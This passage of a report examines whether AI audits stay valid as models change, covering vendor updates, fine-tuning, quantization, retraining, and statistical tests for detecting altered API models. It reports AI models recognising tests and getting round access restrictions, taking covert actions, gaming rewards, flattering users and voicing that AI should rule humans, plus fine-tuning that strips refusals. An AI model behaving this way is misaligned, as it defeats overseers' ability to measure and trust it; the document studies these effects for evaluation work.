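Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month, after complaints became more frequent. It started fixing the bugs on 2 September and reported in a status notice of 12 September, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. The last routing fix reached customers on 18 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

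An audit of the launch version would have given no warning of this, and repeating the audit in August might not have helped much. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Detection would also have depended on which service the auditor used. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. As far as Anthropic could tell, the other two bugs did not affect outside platforms.

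Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that customers use. It received more complaints the following spring, this time about Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) summarises the causes, which were again three separate changes, none of them to the weights or the API.

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude's default reasoning effort because long delays were making the program appear frozen. It announced the change in the program and reversed it on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had started, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction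 to the system prompt to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. This made Claude's coding worse, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes problems that the company's testing missed. The bug with the deleted reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. The new instruction had gone through weeks of internal testing with no sign of harm. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations.

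Users again noticed first, and some investigated in detail. According to *Mystery solved* (2026), Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions before Anthropic explained the problem. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were justified, although the models had not caused the problem. An auditor who tested the same models through the API would have found no decline. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

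### A patch for conversations with people in distress

A change after release can also cause an audit to overstate a model's problems. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The company worked with more than 170 clinicians on the update. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), answers that fell short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common.

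| Type of conversation | Estimated fall in substandard answers in real use | Share of answers meeting the standard in automated tests, August version to October version | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% (677 answers) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% (630 answers) |
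| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% (507 answers) |

The headline figures come from real use and compare the new model with the 15 August version. OpenAI gave only relative reductions, so a 65% fall could mean that substandard answers went from 10% of these conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The conversations are also hard to find, because OpenAI estimated that only about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. To detect enough of them, OpenAI has to accept some false alarms.

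The automated tests show larger improvements in two of the three categories, but may overstate them somewhat. OpenAI built the new tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. This puts the old model at a disadvantage, since even an unchanged model would probably do a little better on a second attempt at questions it had happened to fail. OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to train the model and to define a good answer. Neither point seems enough to explain a jump from 27% to 92%, but an outside auditor using new conversations might well find a smaller improvement.

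The clinicians provide the most independent evidence, although they belonged to a network that OpenAI had assembled. Their ratings compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so they can't confirm the claimed improvement over the August version of GPT-5. Different clinicians agreed about an answer 71% to 77% of the time, whereas two people answering a yes-or-no question at random would agree half the time. Still, a fall of 39% to 52% in undesired answers is substantial, and all three methods showed an improvement.

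OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on its routine safety tests, a comparison that was missing for o1 and o3. Most scores improved, but the share of acceptable answers on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and the hallucination rate on a set of about 4,000 short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. The rise in hallucinations is probably too large to be chance. An auditor who relied on the August results would have slightly overestimated the October model's factual accuracy and greatly underestimated how well it handled delusions.

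When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, it acknowledged that it still needed better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. It shipped the update about two months later and published these results 24 days after that. The new tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when the August version came out, so OpenAI ran them on that version afterwards. An audit at launch could have warned of the problem if the auditor had brought such tests. The low score would have accurately described ChatGPT for about seven weeks.

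OpenAI later added "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge gradually over a conversation. Its evidence that the summaries did not make ordinary chats worse also came from internal testing.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI has become better at announcing changes since April 2025, though unevenly at first. On 2 September, it said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon begin sending sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. Later that month, some GPT-4o users found ChatGPT switching models in the middle of a chat. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who responded to their "strong reactions" by explaining that OpenAI had started testing the routing system. ChatGPT would say which model was active if a user asked. OpenAI had announced the plan, but it seems to have explained the test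 only after users noticed the switching.

Users sometimes complain about changes in a model's behaviour for reasons other than safety or quality. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some people grieved when an AI companion's personality changed. A company that waits for complaints will hear about changes people dislike, but may hear much less about changes that make the model flatter them. Users in the GPT-4o A/B test, for example, seemed to like the new version.

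By August 2026 OpenAI was publishing safety results on the day of an update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes "July" and "August" versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. ChatGPT's ordinary chat used the August versions, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the July ones. An auditor who reported a result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" that month would have had to specify which product she had used. In *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, OpenAI claimed that on difficult financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the new Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with Luna. The Decoder noted in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that nobody had independently verified these figures.

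The fullest disclosure of such a change so far concerns GPT-6 Luna, which reached ChatGPT's free users in early October 2026. On 29 October, OpenAI replaced it with a version of the same name that gives shorter and less flattering answers. It reported the same day that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of its measures. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder questions from 27.2 to 22.8. The score on its mental health benchmark fell from 51.7 to 48.7, with a standard error of about one point for the new version. The drop is probably real if the older score was about as precise.

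OpenAI disclosed that the update had made its product less accurate, which few companies would volunteer and which is close to what it promised in 2025. The disclosure still had gaps. Infobae found the factual error rates only in a chart, without figures in the text. Mixed, a website that covers AI, pointed out that OpenAI's note on the update had no example conversations and no comparative results on flattery. OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode to test for sycophancy, but it advertised a reduction in flattery without publishing a measurement of it.

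The promise to block launches is harder to check, because outsiders seldom hear about a launch that didn't happen. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar". This shows that OpenAI will hold back a major new model on safety grounds, but GPT-4o's fault came from a routine update, which faces different commercial and public pressures.

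OpenAI made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing in October 2025. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) reports that on a version of this test for users under 18, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734, down from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model it replaced. If the score is the share of acceptable answers, as in OpenAI's earlier tests, unacceptable answers rose from about 7% to 27%. The test probably consists of difficult cases, so teenagers would not normally encounter these rates. But OpenAI released the model to free users despite measuring a large decline in an area it had singled out as important. Three weeks later it released the version with more factual errors, although hallucination was on its list of reasons to block a launch.

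OpenAI could fairly defend the decision by saying that a model gets better at some things and worse at others, and that no update would ship if any lower score could block it. The 29 October version still made fewer factual errors than the August model. But under that defence the promise means little, because OpenAI has not said how far a score must fall to block a launch, so neither OpenAI nor an auditor can show whether it kept the promise.

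Scores may also become harder to compare between versions. In the same October report, OpenAI warned that its models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In a test of whether a model would get round restrictions on its access, GPT-6 Sol did so 28% of the time and Luna 15.9%, both less often than their predecessors. The models often justified doing so by reasoning that the environment was artificial. A difference between two versions' scores could therefore come partly from how often each one recognised the test. OpenAI said it was unsure how well such results reflect real use.

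## Experiments comparing one model before and after a change

None of the cases so far gives an auditor a usable figure for *d*, the margin she needs to apply a result from the tested snapshot to the shipped one. Researchers can get closer by using models that anyone may download, or that a developer lets customers fine-tune. They change one thing about a model and ask both versions the same questions. Their experiments show that a small late change can invalidate an earlier finding, though how likely this is depends on the change and on the behaviour the auditor measured.

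### Fine-tuning and refusals

In the best-known early experiment, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave the models 330 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 score each answer for harm. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it respond to nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on harmless everyday instruction data also weakened both models' refusals, though less.

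Those models are old now, but newer ones behave similarly. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models from Meta and Mistral on two everyday datasets and saved 150 snapshots. They tested the snapshots on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a standard benchmark. Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests that the model fulfilled for every combination of model and dataset.

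The size of the rise also depended on chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, the model from one run fulfilled 73% of the requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%. Some of that gap may come from randomness in the answers. Even so, an auditor could not have worked out the result just from knowing the developer's exact data and settings.

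When the Llama model trained on its own answers to the same questions, it became only slightly less safe. Fraser and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar content causes most of the decline in safety. If that holds for larger models, safety should drift less when a developer's late training data resembles what the model already writes.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that training on school mathematics problems weakened refusals in Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, though again less than harmful data did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), drawing partly on Qi and colleagues, describes a sharp rise in unsafe answers as the typical outcome of fine-tuning on harmless data, and reports that the rise sometimes levels off after as few as 100 examples.

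These experiments probably exaggerate what happens at a large developer, because Fraser and colleagues deliberately used data without the safety examples that such a developer would normally mix into late training. OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models, comes closer to ordinary practice because its developers published snapshots from successive stages of post-training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter version on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. The table shows how often the final answer gave real help with a harmful request, as judged by a Claude model.

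| Stage of training | Chat version, SORRY-Bench | Chat version, AILuminate | Reasoning version, SORRY-Bench | Reasoning version, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Final, after preference training and reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, produced nearly all of the improvement. The later stages doubled the chat version's unsafe rate on AILuminate, from about 58 of 1,200 requests to about 118. The model answered each request only once, but this rise is far too large to be chance. On SORRY-Bench, the same stages changed the rate by less than a percentage point. An auditor who had tested the snapshot taken after supervised fine-tuning would have reported half the finished model's unsafe rate on AILuminate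 and nearly the right rate on SORRY-Bench.

There is also evidence that some late training barely affects refusals. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Across several models, sizes and tasks, supervised fine-tuning made the models more harmful, while reinforcement learning had a negligible effect. A developer who added only this kind of reinforcement learning after an audit could cite the result as evidence that the audit still applies.

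That result would be weak support for reinforcement learning in general. Latif and colleagues also tested OLMo snapshots trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The snapshots' unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training in following instructions to 55.7% after more general training. These models had no earlier safety training to preserve, so the spread may be wider than in a finished assistant.

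### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a change that is harder for an auditor to anticipate than weaker refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model sometimes gave dangerous advice, or wrote that AI should rule over humans, in conversations unrelated to code. On a few questions chosen to elicit such responses, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect disappeared when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

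Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It matters here because a developer could truthfully describe the late training as "more coding data", and an auditor would have no obvious reason to repeat her tests of how the model treats people.

Researchers disagree about how often emergent misalignment occurs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the effect robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempted replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found the effect consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. Both findings could be true if most researchers study models and datasets already known to produce the effect. The replication makes it seem less likely that an ordinary update would cause emergent misalignment. However, the effect was concentrated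 in the largest models tested, and commercial developers mostly ship even larger ones.

The misalignment also takes different forms. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice recommend harmful things directly. An auditor who repeated tests for only one of these forms could miss the other. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment also varied from question to question. They used the original model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt, to partly predict which questions would produce misaligned answers. Auditors might be able to use such predictions to aim a second round of tests at the first snapshot's weak points, but outside evaluators seldom see activations.

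The model's description of itself might be a warning sign that is easier to check. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models of three sizes rated their own misalignment before and after fine-tuning on bad answers to trivia questions. The average rating rose from 0.04 to 0.67. A rise like that would be a good reason to test again, but a low rating would be much less useful because a model can be wrong about itself.

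The researchers in these experiments deliberately chose bad data, and no developer would knowingly train an assistant on hidden security flaws. But developers do make mistakes with data. Anthropic, for example, accidentally left a dataset out of Claude Opus 4's training.

### Lower precision and other settings

Quantization lowers the numerical precision of a model's weights or other numbers it uses. It involves no training, so a company might reasonably treat it as an engineering matter. Audits of quantized models have produced conflicting results on whether quantization weakens refusals.

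Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, looked for the reason. He tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, and registered his main tests before collecting their data. When he supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. When he used jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of refusing, the 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8% of the time, down from 45.0%. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The third model, Qwen3-4B, did not change significantly on either test.

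The figures for Qwen2.5-3B come from an AI judge. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies without knowing which version had written each reply. His labels implied an increase of 19 points (95% interval 6 to 33), which is larger than the judge's figure. He and the judge disagreed mostly about replies that the length limit had cut off. We can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of the shift, but not about its size.

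Kaya then added random errors to the weights, as large as the real rounding errors. These shifted the models' behavior by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. When he scaled the real errors up or down, the shift grew or shrank almost in proportion. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, and two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently if the software rounds differently. A common 4-bit format called Q4_K_M shifted neither model's behavior. The usual check that a quantized model is still capable would not have caught the problem. With rounding errors half the real size, the Llama model assigned almost the same probabilities to ordinary text, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

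Averages across models can hide large changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports how often models refused 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The average refusal rate was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but one small Qwen model refused 22.4 percentage points more often at 4 bits, and a slightly larger one refused 15.2 points less often.

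An average can also hide changes in which prompts a single model refuses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) covers a related technique that compresses the model's working memory of the conversation and leaves its weights unchanged. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful prompts barely fell, from 35.6% to 33.4%. But the model complied with about 23 of the 114 prompts it had refused before, so it must also have begun to refuse about 16 others. At 2 bits, most models' refusal rates fell sharply, with Gemma-2-9B's dropping from 72.8% to 13.4%.

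Rates hardly changed at 8 bits in any of the three studies, so going from 16 bits to 8 will probably leave an audited refusal rate about the same. But Kaya's 8-bit versions produced a different verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, even though the overall rates did not change significantly. A model that refused a particular request in the audit may therefore not refuse it after the change, even if its refusal rate stays the same. All this evidence comes from fairly small open models, and nobody has published a comparable test of a large commercial one.

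A user can cause a bigger change in safety by turning on a model's reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes both ways, keeping the weights fixed. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers at every size. The increase was greatest for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, at 9 points (from 31.7% to 40.8%). For the largest model it was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

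### Changes meant to improve behaviour

If a developer adds safety training after an audit, the audit should overstate how often the released model misbehaves. The most thorough before-and-after test of such a change is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then compared the original and retrained models in more than 180 test environments that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

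On these figures, an auditor who had tested the original o3 would have overstated the retrained model's rate of covert actions about thirtyfold. But the retrained models also recognised more often that they were in a test. The researchers showed that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested and more when they believed the situation was real, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the test.

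As a hypothetical example, if the retrained o3 had recognised 80% of the tests and behaved perfectly in all of them, its 0.4% would have come entirely from the other 20%, where its rate would have been 2%. That is five times the published figure, though still much better than 13%. The training probably did help a good deal, but an auditor who wanted to state the rate in ordinary use would need evidence from situations that the model does not take for tests.

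A repair can also hide a problem from the usual tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that researchers first trained on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had, and then on examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The more of these examples a model was trained on, the better it did on the standard questions. But when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, even the models with the most repair training gave misaligned answers again. This happened with two different sources of repair data. An auditor who reran the original audit would have concluded that the repair had worked, and could have found the remaining fault only by changing the context.

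Other repairs reduce one fault but worsen another. Consistency training rewards a model for behaving alike across variations of the same input. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that it suppressed emergent misalignment and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) in models that researchers had deliberately given those faults, but that it made sycophancy worse. The paper recommends adversarial testing both before and after this kind of training.

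Some attempts to make a model safer have little effect. Latif and colleagues tested two methods of making VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. One cut unsafe output from 15.4% to 9.9% and left the model's mathematics score almost unchanged. The other cut unsafe output only to 15.2% and lowered the mathematics score from 93% to 88%. The methods used different amounts of training data, and the researchers trained each model only once, so the results don't establish which method is better. They do show that an auditor learns little about the effects of extra safety training just from knowing that a model received it.

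The same experiment shows how much results can vary between evaluations with the same recorded settings. Before settling on eight answers per prompt, the researchers evaluated the snapshots twice with one answer per prompt. The second method looked 3 points worse than no treatment in one evaluation and 5.5 points better in the other.

### Two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for two snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Such comparisons are rare for frontier models. One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier snapshot completed it in 3 of 10 runs. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer snapshot,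 which AISI received later, completed it in 6 of 10.

The conditions match as far as AISI describes them. Both snapshots attempted the same simulation ten times, with up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per run. AISI does not say whether it kept the agent software around the model unchanged. Its figures for other comparisons also changed. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 completed the simulation in 2 of 10 runs, but AISI's later post gives 3 of 10. AISI first reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on its expert-level hacking tasks, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 68.6%. Extra runs or a revised set of tasks could explain these differences, but so could a change in the set-up that also affected the two snapshots.

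Even if the conditions were identical, a jump from 3 to 6 successes would be weak evidence that the newer snapshot is more capable. The two snapshots made 10 attempts each, and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the snapshots were equally capable, all 167,960 ways of distributing those 9 successes among the 20 attempts would be equally likely. The older snapshot gets 3 or fewer successes in 31,060 of them, or 18.5%. A gap at least as large in the other direction is just as likely, so Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.37.

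Two equally capable snapshots would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time. Since the older snapshot succeeded 3 times, the newer one would have needed 9 successes out of 10 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test does not show that the snapshots are equally capable either, because with ten runs each, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for the older snapshot and 26% to 88% for the newer one.

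Other results do suggest a real difference. The newer snapshot completed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, and the older one never completed it. If the older one also made ten attempts, an exact test of the two simulations together gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including AISI's. It treats the snapshots as separate models, one "early" and one from April, and rates the April one much stronger. The early one was about level with GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI estimates is about three months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the April one is seven months ahead, with a wide margin of error.

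The April snapshot was also the one Anthropic gave its partners, so AISI's first published results described a version that was probably weaker at hacking than the one in use. AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with a later version of the same model. The evidence as a whole seems to support this, although AISI's results of 3 and 6 out of 10 could not have established it alone.

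### Which results carry over

After OpenAI revised several scores for GPT-6 Astra during its launch, the company told Fortune that most evaluations vary "within a few percentage points" depending on the snapshot, the surrounding software and the run. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that Astra's published hallucination rate had gone from 4.2% to 2% and back. An older model's score on a hacking test, that of GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI said the higher figure came from a reasoning level customers could not buy.

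A few percentage points matter little when a model scores 58% on a coding test, but they matter a lot for a behaviour that should almost never happen. The auditor in the invented example found that the model falsely denied being an AI 0.2% of the time. A margin of 2 points would allow the shipped version to do so 2.2% of the time, which is eleven times as often. OpenAI's claim about its snapshots could therefore be right and still not give her a usable value for *d*.

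Average rates of refusing plainly harmful requests are the results most likely to carry over to the shipped version, if the developer only lowered the precision, to no less than 8 bits, or added training that included safety examples. The small change in GPT-5's extremism score after its October update fits this, but the doubling in OLMo 3 is a serious exception. Sycophancy may also settle before the last stage of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares earlier stages of OLMo 3 and another open family, Tülu 3, with the finished models. On its measure of agreement, the stage just before the last scored between 0.73 and 0.99, and the base models mostly scored near zero. But GPT-4o became sycophantic in an update a year after launch, so a tendency that has settled by release can still change later.

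Results about refusals under pressure are less safe to carry over, because jailbreaks and forced openings exposed changes that more ordinary conditions did not. Rates of deception or covert action are also less safe to carry over, because training can cut or restore them and they depend on whether the model recognises the test. Success on long tasks can also rise quickly, because a model must get many steps right in a row and small gains on each step compound. If a task had 32 independent steps that all had to succeed, raising the chance of success per step from 96% to 98% would raise the chance of finishing from 27% to 52%.

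It is unclear whether an ordinary update changes a model more or less than these experiments do. Most of the experiments used small models, left out safety data or deliberately chose harmful data, which probably made the effects larger. Developers also test candidate models before release and can discard those that do badly. But a developer's late training may use far more data and computing power than a university can afford, and may change several things at once. Testing candidates makes a behaviour more stable between versions only if the developer tests for that behaviour, and OpenAI did not test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o.

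## Detecting a changed model from outside

The researchers in the previous section had access to both versions of a model. An outside auditor usually has access only to the current version, through an API, and may not know whether it has changed since she tested it. She can look for a change by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

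Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and medical exam questions. In one task, they gave each version 1,000 whole numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to think step by step and say whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 83.6% to 35.2%, on a task that involved repeated arithmetic on the digits of a number.

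Critics objected that the study had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability, and the paper's own figures give this objection considerable support. In June, GPT-4 labelled 499 of the 500 composite numbers and 488 of the 500 primes as composite. It would have scored 99.8% on composites alone and 2.4% on primes alone, so its 51.1% accuracy mostly reflects the mix of numbers in the test. GPT-4 had also stopped showing its working, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When Chen and colleagues left out the request to think step by step, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0% between the two versions.

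The March version of GPT-4 seems to have really calculated its answers. Chen and colleagues checked its working on eight numbers chosen at random and found the logic mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven. The same prompt got much worse answers in June, though a different prompt might have done better. The study therefore shows a large change in behaviour but leaves open how much ability GPT-4 had lost. An auditor checking commitments on behaviour would care about the change in behaviour, but would still want to try other wordings before reporting that a model could no longer do something.

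Chen and colleagues also knew in advance they had two different models, because OpenAI offered them as separate dated snapshots. An auditor looking for a silent update has to work out whether a lower score reflects a change or chance, and has to keep paying for the tests. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

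### The question as a statistical test

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat detecting a changed model as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model an API serves today gives each possible answer to each test prompt with the same probability as the reference model does. The reference can be published weights that the auditor runs herself, or answers that she recorded earlier from the same API.

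The auditor collects answers from both models, measures how different the two sets are, and calculates the *p*-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. If the *p*-value is below a level she set in advance, usually 5%, she rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that something has changed.

An auditor can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed or miss a real change. A test's significance level is the probability of a false alarm, and its power is the probability that it will detect a particular change. A stricter significance level lowers the power, which the auditor can restore only by sending more queries, and those cost money. The usual 5% level is far too lax for continuous monitoring. An auditor who tested an unchanged model every hour for a year would run 8,760 tests and could expect about 438 false alarms.

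Researchers often compare tests by AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on the level chosen. It is the probability that a test measures a bigger difference when the model has changed than when it hasn't. A test no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues' own test compares complete pieces of text. In their main experiments, they used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian. They collected an average of ten continuations per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, from the reference model and from the model under test.

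The test measures the similarity of two continuations of the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If the models are identical, a continuation should resemble those from the other model about as much as those from its own. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity within the first model's set of continuations, plus the average within the second's, minus twice the average between the sets. If continuations matched at 6 positions on average within each set but at only 5 between the sets, the statistic would be 6 + 6 − 10 = 2. To see whether chance could produce a value that large, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the continuations into two random sets and recalculate the statistic. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one.

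With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had altered, for instance by lowering the numerical precision or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It also detected a single pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts had nothing to do with code.

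In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues used the test on nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models through APIs. Of the 31 endpoints they examined (each is one company's service for one model), 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. Chance would account for only one or two of these. Some endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1.

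Later researchers had less success with the same test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's power against quantized versions of smaller models was always below 20% and usually close to 5%, which is no better than raising alarms at random. The paper also found that the distance between copies of the same model could be quite large, even at a reputable provider. An auditor therefore needs to know how much a provider's honest copies differ from one another before she can interpret a distance.

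### Ranking each answer against a local copy

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, test how typical an API's answers are of the reference model. The auditor sends the API 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and requests one answer to each. She then generates 100 answers to each prompt with a copy of the reference model on her own computer.

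She then scores each answer. The local copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, so she looks up the rank of every token in the answer, takes its logarithm and averages the results. An answer full of unlikely tokens gets a high score. Next, she works out what share of the 100 local answers score lower than the API's answer. If the two models are the same, the API's answer is one more draw from the same pool, so the share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. Over 100 prompts, the shares should then be spread evenly across that range. If they bunch up, the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of evenness, rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same.

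A provider might send only some requests to an altered model, so Zhu and colleagues report the power of their rank-based test (its chance of detecting the change) averaged over every possible proportion, from none to all. Against 4-bit versions, the test averaged 0.39 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.59 for Mistral-7B and 0.64 for Llama-3.2-3B. Gao and colleagues' test averaged 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63 on the same models. The rank-based test did much better, at 0.86 to 0.90, when Zhu and colleagues added a hidden system prompt designed to jailbreak the model.

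Both tests mostly missed 8-bit versions, which matters less for average refusal rates than for findings about particular prompts, as Kaya's experiments showed.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the tests on commercial services. As a control, they compared each model with itself running on a different type of graphics chip. The table shows how often each test found a significant difference at the 5% level.

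| Model | Where it ran | Rank-based test | Gao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Researchers' own machine (control) | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Nebius | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Novita | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Researchers' own machine (control) | 5.8% | 13.8% |
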